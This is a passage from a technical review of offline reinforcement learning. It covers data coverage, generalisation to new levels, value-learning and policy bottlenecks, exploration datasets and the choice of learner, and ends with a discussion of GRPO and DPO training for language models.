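A dataset of 100 transitions misses the step 13 per cent of the time when *C* = 16.7 and 98 per cent of the time when *C* = 1,667. When the step is missing, the two corridors produce identical data, so any learner has to make the same choice in both. It loses 6.1 by going left in one corridor, or 2 by going right in the other. Whatever network or learning rule the learner uses, a dataset needs about 2.1 × *C* transitions to have a 50 per cent chance of including the step.

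Long episodes make the requirement much stricter. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020), Wang, Foster and Kakade considered problems in which every policy's Q-values are a weighted sum of known features, and the data vary enough in every feature to fit the weights. They proved that in some of these problems, even estimating the value of one given policy requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with episode length. Good features and varied data are therefore not enough without stronger coverage of the states and actions themselves.

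### Data that favour one algorithm over another

The earlier Atari and robot comparisons showed that the ranking of algorithms can change with the source of the data. The papers on BCQ and REM each reported strong results for their own method, and Xi and colleagues tried to explain this conflict. They point out that the BCQ experiments used data from a partly trained agent, while REM learned from recordings of an agent's whole training run.

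They derive an upper limit on extrapolation error that contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N \, \pi_\beta(a \mid s)}}$$

where *N* is the number of visits to a state and π_β is the behaviour policy. For an action the collector took half the time, this factor is 1.41/√*N*. For one it took 1 per cent of the time, it is 10/√*N*, about seven times as large. A learner such as REM, which considers every action, should therefore do best when the collector spread its choices evenly. BCQ ignores actions that the collector seldom took, so it avoids the largest errors when the data are concentrated on a few actions. But if those actions are bad, it has little to choose from. Xi and colleagues found that BCQ did poorly on data with low average returns, and they modified it to favour the episodes with the highest returns.

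This plausibly explains the direction of the effect, but not its size. Their calculation assumes that the learned policy picks all actions equally often, whereas a Q-learner picks the actions with the highest estimates. An overestimated rare action can therefore do more damage than the calculation suggests.

### Training levels and test levels

To test whether a policy copes with new environments, an experimenter has to keep some environments out of the data. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* with Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. They collected data on 200 levels of each game, used 50 more to choose settings, and tested the policies on 100 others. The generalisation gap is the average score on the training levels minus the average on the test levels.

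They compared behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, with BCQ, CQL and IQL. They also tested two transformers that predict the next action from a sequence of earlier events. One of these, Decision Transformer, also takes the desired return as an input.

The main dataset for each game had a million transitions from a fully trained PPO agent. On both training and test levels, online PPO beat every offline method, and behaviour cloning was the best of the offline methods. The transformers came close to behaviour cloning on the training levels but fell well behind on the test levels, so a comparison on training levels alone would have hidden much of the difference.

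Copying has an advantage when the data come from an expert, so Mediratta and colleagues mixed in data from an earlier PPO agent that scored half as much. Behaviour cloning still came first on the test levels. However, all the methods had a similar generalisation gap on average, so behaviour cloning seems to have won mainly because it had learned the training levels better. Mediratta and colleagues note that methods on Procgen usually fail to fit all the training levels, rather than fitting them too closely.

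The ranking changed when the methods were trained and tested on a single level. With mixed data from that level, the offline reinforcement learning methods matched or beat behaviour cloning on most games. This agrees with earlier studies and makes it less likely that faulty code caused the poor results on many levels. Someone who tested on only one level could have recommended an algorithm that did worse than behaviour cloning on 200 levels.

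The test score matters more than the generalisation gap, though the gap helps to explain the score. A small gap alone is not a sign of skill. A policy that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero, because it plays equally badly everywhere.

### More levels or more transitions

Mediratta and colleagues then varied the number of levels while keeping each dataset at a million transitions, which gave about 5,000 transitions per level with 200 levels and about ten with 100,000. With more levels, test scores rose substantially for all the offline methods they show, while training scores hardly changed. Increasing the data from one million to ten million transitions on the same 200 levels improved scores only slightly, and the gap between training and test scores stayed about the same.

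New levels therefore helped more than extra recordings of old ones. But the agents recording the data also changed, because each number of levels had its own PPO agents, trained on those levels. An agent trained on 100,000 levels may behave in ways that transfer more easily, so part of the gain may come from better behaviour in the data as well as from more varied levels. Recording the same agent on different numbers of levels would separate these effects.

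The comparison with online PPO doesn't isolate exploration either, because PPO also had more data and could correct its own mistakes. The PPO agents trained for 25 million steps of their own play, compared with a million transitions in the main offline datasets. Quantity alone doesn't explain the gap, since the offline methods still fell short of PPO when trained on a larger dataset of 25 million suboptimal transitions.

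The result for behaviour cloning extends at least partly beyond games. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, agents learned from 452 human demonstrations and then followed 500 new instructions. Behaviour cloning had a higher average score and success rate on the new instructions than CQL and BCQ, although BCQ had succeeded slightly more often on the training instructions. With longer training, all three methods improved on the training instructions, but their scores on the new ones began to fall.

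### Later tests in new environments

Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, also found an advantage for online learning in a navigation experiment. Song trained PPO and behaviour cloning to find their way through four simulated indoor scenes, then tested them in 14 new ones. Behaviour cloning learned from the shortest path for each of 2,000 start-goal pairs per scene, while PPO learned from its own attempts. Behaviour cloning succeeded on about 96 per cent of familiar pairs, but PPO outperformed it in new scenes and on new pairs in familiar scenes, where PPO succeeded 96.75 per cent of the time.

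Doubling the number of demonstrations brought behaviour cloning almost level with PPO on a measure that rewards short routes, but behaviour cloning still reached fewer goals. Song suggests that PPO combines pieces of earlier trips, including failed ones, into new routes. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and the paper's PPO update uses the full sum of recorded rewards, without the bootstrapping that lets Q-learning join episodes together. A simpler possibility is that PPO often got lost in training and learned to recover, while the shortest-path demonstrations contained no mistakes to recover from. Song tested no offline reinforcement learning method, so the result supports the finding of Mediratta and colleagues only where it compares online learning with behaviour cloning.

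Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they deliberately underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that these algorithms' poor results on new levels depend more on the pattern of the underestimates than on their size. They used a simulated two-jointed arm whose hand has to reach a central target. The shoulder had four possible positions around a circle in training and could be anywhere on the circle in testing. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change the correct movement, so the values should be the same in every position.

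They trained networks directly on correct Q-values that they had lowered by chosen amounts. Some networks got the same reductions in all four positions, and others got reductions that varied with position. The table gives the networks' average returns. The best possible return is about 1.

| Largest underestimate | Same in every position: training | Same in every position: test | Varying with position: training | Varying with position: test |
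| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

With underestimates of up to 1, both kinds of network scored perfectly on the training positions, but one scored 0.99 on new positions and the other 0.68. A benchmark that tested only the training positions would have given them equal scores.

In a separate test, Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on data from one shoulder position. With a mixture of good and bad data, it scored 0.34 on new positions. Adding rotated copies of the data raised the score to 0.68, and an extra penalty for giving different outputs for rotated versions of the same scene raised it to 0.96. These are large gains, but on one small task with a known symmetry. Most games have no such simple rule for what should stay the same between levels, so the result doesn't yet explain the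 Procgen scores.

### Good values and poor policies

An offline agent can also fail in the environment it trained on, for different reasons. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) distinguish three such reasons: its value estimates may be wrong, its policy may make poor use of good estimates, or its policy may fail in states it reaches only in evaluation.

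To compare the first two causes, they used algorithms that learn the values before training the policy, so they could give the two stages different amounts of data. If giving a stage more data raised the score, that stage was limiting performance. The study covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs.

They compared three ways of turning values into a policy. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies recorded actions but gives better ones more weight:

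$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim D}\left[e^{\alpha(Q(s,a) - V(s))} \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

*V*(*s*) is the estimated value of the state, and α sets how strongly the policy favours good actions. A transition with weight e¹⁰ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so AWR can learn from only a small part of the data. DDPG+BC adjusts the policy's action to raise its Q-value and adds a term that keeps the action close to the recorded ones. SfBC proposes several actions like those in the data and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

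The table gives scores for some of the tasks, all with values learned by IQL and averaged over the different amounts of data. The scales differ between tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task and data | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, data from exploring agents | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, data from exploring agents | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Walker2d, D4RL | 73 | 81 | 68 |
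| Hopper, D4RL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Large maze for a four-legged robot | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm with camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Each row uses the same value-learning method, so the large differences on the exploratory data come from how the policy used the values. DDPG+BC did about as well as AWR or better in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. But AWR would have ranked first in a test on the robot arm alone, and a test on the maze would have favoured SfBC. In that maze, where rewards are rare and routes are long, the choice of value-learning method mattered more than that of policy method.

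### Errors on recorded states and on visited states

Park and colleagues measured the remaining cause by comparing each learned policy π with an expert policy π*:

$$\text{error}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[(\pi(s) - \pi^*(s))^2\right]$$

They calculated this error for three sets of states ρ: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the learned policy visited in evaluation. They then continued training offline IQL agents online on six D4RL tasks. In many of these tasks, the errors on the training and held-out data stayed flat while the error on visited states fell. The error on visited states was also the best predictor of the score.

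This agrees with the tandem experiments and suggests a reason to prefer varied data over expert data. When Park and colleagues added noise to the actions of expert collectors in two environments, the data contained worse actions but covered more states, and the offline agents generally performed better.

A good policy can have a high error because it differs from the expert, for example by going round the other side of an obstacle. Online training also changes the value estimates, so a falling error on visited states doesn't prove that the policy network was the problem. Park and colleagues also tested whether the policy was making full use of the learned Q-function. They kept the Q-function fixed and, during evaluation, shifted each action slightly in the direction that raised its Q-value. Scores rose in many tasks without any retraining, so in those tasks the values contained useful information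 that the policy hadn't used.

### A billion transitions

A year later, much of the same team found a setting in which value learning did limit performance. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough data would let existing offline algorithms solve tasks that need long sequences of decisions. They generated up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount, for each of four difficult robot tasks.

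None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at the hardest, moving eight cubes. Scores often stopped improving well below 100 per cent. Enlarging one method's networks 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve them. Poor coverage is an unlikely explanation, since the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripted collector. The team had also removed test goals that might require the agent to handle states outside the data.

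One proposed explanation for the poor results on the robot tasks is the number of steps over which errors can build up. In a simpler test, an agent had to learn which of two actions was correct in each of up to 4,096 states, and every mistake sent it back to the start. In the largest version, value information passes through 4,096 estimates to reach the first state with ordinary Q-learning targets, but through only 64 with 64-step targets. As the number of states grew, scores fell faster with ordinary targets than with 64-step targets. On the robot tasks, multi-step targets and other methods that reduce the number of steps improved results considerably.

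The 2025 paper describes its findings as complementary to those of 2024, which seems right. In the earlier tests, policies often failed in unfamiliar states. The later tests removed most of that difficulty, but long tasks were still hard. An offline score that stays flat as the dataset grows can therefore be caused by unfamiliar states or by the length of the task.

But shortening the chain can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this can happen even with unlimited data if a learner considers only segments of fixed length. For example, suppose a learner in the corridor judges each action only by the next two rewards. It will value going right from cell 1 at 0 and take the left exit for a reward of 2, no matter how many walks to the right are in its data. Multi-step targets avoid this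 particular mistake because they end with a value estimate that covers later rewards.

### Offline values as a start for online learning

Fine-tuning tests whether a good offline result gives an agent a head start when it begins to collect its own data, because the offline-trained agent itself continues to learn. The Atari comparison tested this less directly. REM's offline lead over QR-DQN disappeared online, but each agent started online training from scratch.

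Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, prove that even an accurate Q-function may not help. They consider episodes of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1, where *d* features describe the environment. The agent starts with a Q-function whose error is at most ζ*H* for every action in every state. In the worst case, to bring its average shortfall down to ε, it still needs at least on the order of

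$$\frac{H^3 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

online episodes. An agent without any offline training can achieve the same rate. Halving the permitted shortfall makes the required number of episodes four times as large for both.

The limit applies when the permitted shortfall is small compared with the error in the pretrained values. Suppose one action is worth 1.00, another is worth 1.05, and each estimate may be wrong by 0.1. The estimates can't reliably identify the better action, so the agent has to try both. If a loss of 0.05 is acceptable, the agent can choose either action without testing both. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that values close to the truth will save online data, but it doesn't show that pretraining is usually useless.

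Li and Zhang also show that pretraining helps when each pretrained Q-value is either exactly right or wrong by at least some amount β. An algorithm can then detect the regions where the values are wrong, explore those and rely on the pretrained values elsewhere. This resembles a maze in which the data cover some starting points but not others. The condition is an idealisation, because a neural network's estimates are hardly ever exactly right.

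### Choosing which agent to fine-tune

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to choose among offline-trained agents when online data are limited. For each of 23 datasets, they trained 16 candidates using four algorithms with four settings each. They then allowed a million online transitions in total, divided into 200 rounds of fine-tuning to share among the candidates. Each round used 4,000 transitions for training and 1,000 to measure the new policy's score.

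The active method gives every candidate a first round. It then fits a straight line to each candidate's recent scores to predict its future scores. It favours candidates that could plausibly beat the best score so far, given the uncertainty of the prediction. If a candidate stops improving, the method can switch to another.

In the table, 0 is the score of random actions and 100 is the best score any candidate could have reached with full knowledge of how fine-tuning would go. Each score is an average over one group of datasets.

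| Datasets | Random candidate, no fine-tuning | Best candidate, no fine-tuning | Random candidate, fine-tuned | All candidates, fine-tuned equally | Active choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazes | −13.3 | 14.8 | 67.0 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| Pushing an object | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Swimmer | 5.5 | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Hopper | −0.2 | 1.1 | 53.0 | 33.8 | 87.2 |
| All 23 datasets | 16.3 | 28.6 | 64.3 | 63.1 | 82.3 |

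In the mazes, the average offline-trained agent did worse than random actions, yet fine-tuning brought scores close to 100. A low offline score therefore doesn't mean an agent will learn badly online. Some agents improved and then got worse, and changing only the random seed could change the outcome. On Hopper, sharing the rounds equally gave each candidate about 12, too few for agents that improved only after a long delay.

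These results don't show that offline rankings are useless for choosing an agent to fine-tune. Bozkurt and colleagues don't report how closely the candidates' offline ranks matched their final ranks, and they didn't test the strategy of fine-tuning the candidate with the best offline score. Their offline agents were also weak. On expert data for Hopper, the best of the 16 scored 0.1, although CQL with its original code had come close to the expert's level on similar data. Each candidate had only 200,000 offline updates, a fifth of the number Fujimoto and Gu used. Better-trained candidates might keep more of their offline order after fine-tuning.

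### What each result supports

| Observation | What it supports | Further test for a stronger claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One learner beats another on a single dataset, over several seeds | It learned a better policy from those data | For a general ranking, retrain both on data from different collectors, with equal tuning |
| An offline policy scores well in its training environment | It handled the actions and states it met there | To find out which it handles well, measure its errors separately on recorded and newly visited states |
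| Two policies score equally on the training levels | They perform equally well on those levels | To compare them on new levels, test both on levels kept out of the data |
| A policy has a small gap between training and test levels | It does about equally well, or equally badly, on both | To show skill on new levels, compare its test score with random play and a strong online agent |
| More transitions don't raise the score | The amount of data is probably not the main limit | To find the limit, vary the coverage, the length of the task and the way the policy uses the values, one at a time |
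| A pretrained Q-function is close to correct | Its estimates are useful for decisions where small errors don't matter | To show that it saves online data, count the transitions it needs to reach a set score and compare with an untrained agent |
| One candidate has the best offline score | It is the best choice if nobody will train it further | To predict the best agent after fine-tuning, give all candidates the same online budget and compare their ranks before and after |

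## Measuring exploration by giving its data to a fixed learner

An offline score depends on both the algorithm and the dataset, so an experimenter can also compare methods of collecting data by training the same offline learner on each method's data. Each method's score is the return of the policy that the learner produces. With Q-learning in the corridor, a method that only uses the left exit would score 2, and one that has walked to both exits would score 8.1. The reward earned while collecting data doesn't count, so giving up reward to explore doesn't lower a method's score.

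### Collect, relabel, learn

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, ran this experiment on simulated robots. Their procedure, ExORL, has three steps:

1. A collector acts for a million transitions without seeing any task reward. It stores each state, action and next state.
2. The experimenter chooses a task and computes its reward for every stored transition.
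3. An offline learner makes 500,000 updates on the labelled data, and the experimenter tests its policy in ten live episodes.

Because the reward comes second, one dataset can serve several tasks. Yarats and colleagues labelled the same recordings of a two-legged robot for standing, walking and running. They compared nine collectors, eight of which reward themselves for some form of exploration:

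| Kind of collector | What it rewards itself for | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Nothing | Uniformly random actions |
| Curiosity | Reaching states or transitions that a learned model predicts badly | ICM, Disagreement, RND |
| Coverage | Spreading its visits over many states | APT, Proto |
| Skills | Learning a set of distinct behaviours | DIAYN, SMM, APS |

The learners were behaviour cloning, three offline algorithms (CRR, CQL and TD3+BC) and plain TD3, which has no safeguard designed for fixed data. On the exploratory data, TD3 usually beat all three offline algorithms. Yarats and colleagues suggest that with varied data, the learner has fewer unfamiliar actions to misjudge and more pieces of behaviour to combine. If so, good exploration can partly replace the safeguards used on narrower data.

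The size of TD3's lead is less certain. Yarats and colleagues tuned the offline algorithms on data from an agent learning to make a robot run, so the chosen settings suited data collected for one task. With a weak enough penalty, TD3+BC is almost the same algorithm as TD3, so tuning it on exploratory data might have removed much of that lead.

Exploratory data were most useful for new tasks. Yarats and colleagues trained TD3 on the experience of an agent that had learned to stand, and then on data from the Proto collector. Across four tasks for the same robot, the Proto data raised the average score by 106 per cent. A mixture that was only a quarter exploratory data did nearly as well on new tasks as exploratory data alone.

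More exploration did not always help. For a robot arm reaching a target, random actions gave better data than any of the other eight collectors, which had sent the arm far from the workspace. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect with world models, where data from pure exploration hurt performance on some hard tasks. The best collector also depended on the amount of data, with DIAYN best on small datasets and ICM on large ones.

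### A study with a single learner

In the concurrent study *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) trained only CRR, which copies the recorded actions that its Q-values rate as better than average. They compared seven collectors on 14 control tasks, with up to five million transitions each. None of the seven saw the task reward, and two used a learned model to plan a route to unfamiliar states. For reference, they also collected data with an ordinary online agent that saw the reward.

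The table gives CRR's scores on the largest datasets for some of the tasks and collectors. The maximum is 1,000, and the last row averages all 14 tasks.

| Task | Random | ICM | RND | RND with planning | Agent that saw the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 943 | 901 | 922 | 973 | 984 |
| The same, without the easy starting positions | 0 | 882 | 927 | 939 | 974 |
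| Turn an object with a finger (hard) | 544 | 366 | 567 | 975 | 977 |
| Reach a target (easy) | 955 | 612 | 868 | 901 | 767 |
| Walk | 147 | 60 | 84 | 97 | 978 |
| Average of 14 tasks | 494 | 364 | 561 | 624 | 935 |

On average, random data were about as good as data from most of the curiosity methods, and better than ICM's. But this depends on the environment. In the ball-catching task, random actions sometimes catch the ball from an easy starting position, but without those positions they gave CRR nothing to learn from. Lambert and colleagues trained three policies on each dataset, which measures how much CRR varies between runs but not how much the data would vary if a collector ran again.

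The two studies got different results for the walking robot. In Lambert and colleagues' study, CRR scored only 60 for walking after training on five million transitions from ICM. Yarats and colleagues nearly solved standing and walking with a million transitions from collectors that included ICM, and TD3 was their strongest learner. The choice of learner may explain the difference, but the collectors' code also differed. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect both the limits of CRR and the quality of the data.

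### Reward-free exploration in theory

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) had already formalized this approach. In the exploration phase, an agent plays *K* episodes without seeing a reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to compute a near-optimal policy using only the data from those episodes. An agent that needs fewer episodes to do this explores better.

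Their algorithm explores by setting itself targets:

1. For each state and each time step, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. An existing online algorithm then learns policies that reach the state as often as possible.
2. It puts all these policies in a pool, draws from the pool at random and records the episodes they produce.
3. It counts how often each action led to each next state, which gives an estimated model of the environment.
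4. When a reward function arrives, it plans in that model.

Let *S* be the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in an episode and ε the permitted shortfall from the best return. For small ε, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$K \approx \frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. With high probability, the same records then yield a near-optimal policy for every reward function, even if someone chooses each new one after seeing the earlier results. Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of *H*²*S*²*A*/ε² episodes. An agent that knows its reward function in advance needs only about *H*²*SA*/ε². In an environment with 100 states, preparing for every possible reward can therefore take roughly 100 times as many episodes.

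Some states are so hard to reach that no agent can study them well, but they hardly affect the return. If no policy can reach a state more than once in a million episodes, and an episode has 20 steps worth at most 1 each, ignoring that state lowers the average return per episode by at most 0.00002. For the remaining states, the algorithm keeps the concentrability coefficient below a fixed limit for every policy at once.

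The proof assumes a finite table of states and actions, episodes of fixed length and rewards between 0 and 1. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to environments that *d* known features can describe. According to *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), the number of episodes this extension requires grows with *d*³*H*⁶/ε² and no longer depends on the number of states. Neither result covers a neural network that learns its own features.

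In the tabular case, a dataset that works well for one planner works well for any other that solves the estimated model accurately, but a dataset that works well for one deep offline learner does not necessarily work well for others.

Relabelling also requires a reward that the experimenter can compute from stored transitions. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, point out that in some tasks an agent learns whether it has succeeded only by reaching the goal. The experimenter then can't relabel the data, so the agent has to start the new task with its exploring policy instead. That policy may cover much less of the environment than the data does. In a maze with several rooms, some collectors visited many regions during training but ended with policies that stayed mostly in one. Collectors can therefore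 rank differently by their final policies than by their data.

### Retraining after exploration

An exploration bonus can improve an agent's data while making its policy worse. Suppose the corridor agent has left by the right exit 99 times and by the left exit once, and that it gets a bonus of 10/√*n* the *n*th time it uses an exit. With the bonus, going left is worth 2 + 7.1 = 9.1, and going right is worth 0.81 × (10 + 1) = 8.9. The agent goes left and earns 2, although it already has the data to learn a policy that earns 8.1.

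*Offline Pretraining for Online RL* (Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by using two policies. One explores with a bonus and collects all the online data. At the end, a separate policy trains from scratch on everything recorded, using only the task reward and a cautious offline algorithm. This retraining takes more computation but no further interaction.

| Online method | Tasks | Average score without retraining | With a bonus and retraining | Gain |
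| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | Six tasks with a robot hand or in a kitchen | 66.7 | 84.3 | 26% |
| Cal-QL | The same six, with fewer online steps | 65.6 | 75.0 | 14% |
| RLPD with a bonus | Two running tasks with rare rewards | 27.5 | 73.0 | 165% |

The first two gains reflect both the bonus and the retraining, because the original IQL and Cal-QL agents had no bonus. With retraining, Cal-QL's score fell on two of the three kitchen tasks. In the last row, both agents explored with a bonus, so the comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of retraining alone. However, it covers only two tasks, and retraining sampled the rare successes more often than they occurred in the data.

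Two further tests give better evidence that the bonus was limiting the policies' performance. Sobol Mark and colleagues tracked the bonus on two tasks and found that it never faded to zero, and in a maze it grew during training. They then trained a new policy on the same data but left the bonus in the reward. This policy did much worse than the one trained on the task reward alone, so a fresh start does not explain the improvement. An exploring agent's own score can therefore greatly understate how useful its data are.

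The choice of offline learner also mattered. When Sobol Mark and colleagues retrained with TD3 instead of IQL, the Q-values exploded and TD3 learned nothing useful on either of the two tasks they tried. Yarats and colleagues found the opposite. Sobol Mark's tasks were harder to explore, and a bonus that widens coverage may still leave too many gaps for a learner without safeguards.

### A grid of collectors and learners

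If learners handle gaps in the data differently, the ranking of collectors can depend on which learner the experimenter picked. In the earlier example, action A is worth 1.0 and action B is worth 0.2, but a network with no data on B estimates its value at 1.3. Suppose a third action, C, is worth 1.5, but a network with no data on C estimates its value at 0.9. A narrow collector always takes A, and a wide collector takes all three actions equally often. One learner chooses each action as often as it appears in the data, and the other is a Q-learner.

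| | Copying | Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow collector | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wide collector | 0.9 | 1.5 |

With copying, the narrow collector wins by 0.1. With Q-learning, the wide collector wins by 1.3. Statisticians call this an interaction, and measure it by subtracting one difference from the other:

$$I = (1.5 - 0.2) - (0.9 - 1.0) = 1.4$$

If *I* were zero, changing the collector would have the same effect on both learners, and either learner would do for the test. Averaging over the learners gives the wide collector 1.2 and the narrow one 0.6, which hides the reversal. But an interaction doesn't always reverse the order of the collectors. If copying scored 1.1 on the wide data, *I* would still be nonzero, at 1.2, but the wide collector would score higher with both learners.

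In ExORL, the best learner depended on the data. TD3+BC did best on data that an agent had collected for one task, while plain TD3 did better on exploratory data. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that adapt to a new task from a history of attempts. DQN did best on early, low-quality histories but was much weaker than the offline algorithms on late, near-optimal ones. The experimenters did not fully tune the algorithms for each kind of data, which may account for part of the difference.

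In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of scheduling problems, changing the learner reversed the ranking of the data collectors. The paper's new algorithm, CDQAC, scored 10.68 per cent after training on random solutions and 13.06 per cent after training on solutions from a genetic algorithm, where lower is better. Copying did best on the genetic algorithm's data.

Other learners rank in much the same order across datasets. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares six learners that receive their task only after training, on nine combinations of ExORL data and environment. The paper's own method had the highest average in seven of the nine. The datasets can differ greatly. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the random, DIAYN and RND data as having low, medium and high diversity of states, respectively.

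Several recent studies compare collectors without reporting a full grid:

- Suttle, Suresh and Nieto-Granda (2025), in *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested collectors that maximise different measures of how widely they spread their visits. Data from their new measure gave better policies than data from RND, SMM or the standard measure (Shannon entropy) on every task. They beat data from a fourth rival, Rényi entropy, on 80 per cent of tasks.
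- *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) relabelled each dataset for every possible goal and trained offline Q-learning on it. Data from several agents exploring in parallel let the learner reach far more goals than data from one exploring agent or a random policy. Sharing data had harmed the agents in the ensemble experiments, but here a separate learner used the data.
- *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) compared exploration methods for a robot that has to find the place shown in a picture. In simulation, one hour of data from the best method gave about the same success rate as three hours from another.

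Each of these results could change with a different learner. Comparing results from separate benchmarks doesn't solve this problem, because the tasks differ as well as the data collectors. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, IQL did best on data from trained agents, BCQ on data from scripted controllers, and ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, on data from people. But the data from people and scripts mostly covered different tasks, so the source of the data may not explain why different learners did best.

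A proper grid gives every collector the same tasks and the same number of transitions, and trains every learner on every dataset. With the nine collectors, five learners and ten runs per combination that Yarats and colleagues used, this takes 450 training runs per task. At their two hours per run, that is about 900 hours on a single GPU. Using only TD3 and one cautious learner would cut this to 360 hours and still include the contrast that mattered most in these experiments.

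## The three settings in language-model training

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning also have to decide where the data come from. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a rollout is a complete response. Usually the response gets a single reward at the end, either from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like the response.

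Adding a token to a text always has the same result, so a stored response is an exact record of what happened at each step. But when the model uses a tool such as a search engine, the same action can get different replies. The Qwen3 models in many of the experiments below choose among about 152,000 tokens at every step, so any dataset leaves almost all possible actions untried, though pretraining has already made most of them very unlikely.

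### What each method stores and discards

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used version of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a second network to predict returns:

1. The current model writes a group of responses to each prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker or reward model gives each response a reward.
3. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation.
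4. The model makes one update, or a few, and discards the responses.

If one response in a group of eight is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = 2.65, and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt *x*, a preferred one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$:

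$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_ref is a reference model (usually a frozen copy of the starting model), σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from the reference. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the responses, so DPO can learn from a fixed dataset. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO this way to train a research agent without online interaction. The starting model made several attempts at each task, and pairing the two best with the two worst gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering.

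| Method | Who writes the responses | What training stores | When it discards them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-policy GRPO or PPO | The current model | One batch with its rewards | After one update or a few |
| Asynchronous training | A copy that may be several updates old | Responses waiting for the trainer | After the trainer has used them |
| GRPO with replay | The current model and recent earlier versions | Recent responses, their advantages and token probabilities | At an age limit or when the buffer is full |
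| Semi-online DPO | A copy refreshed every few updates | The pairs from that copy | When newer pairs replace them |
| Offline DPO | The starting model, another model or people | A fixed set of pairs | Never |

### One loss function, from offline to online

DPO can train on responses from any source, so an experimenter can move from offline to online training without changing the loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A copy of the model generated the responses and received the latest weights every *s* updates. Training is online when *s* = 1. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses.

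Each mathematics pair contained a correct response and a wrong one, while each pair for general instructions contained the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and the scores on two instruction-following tests judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
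| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

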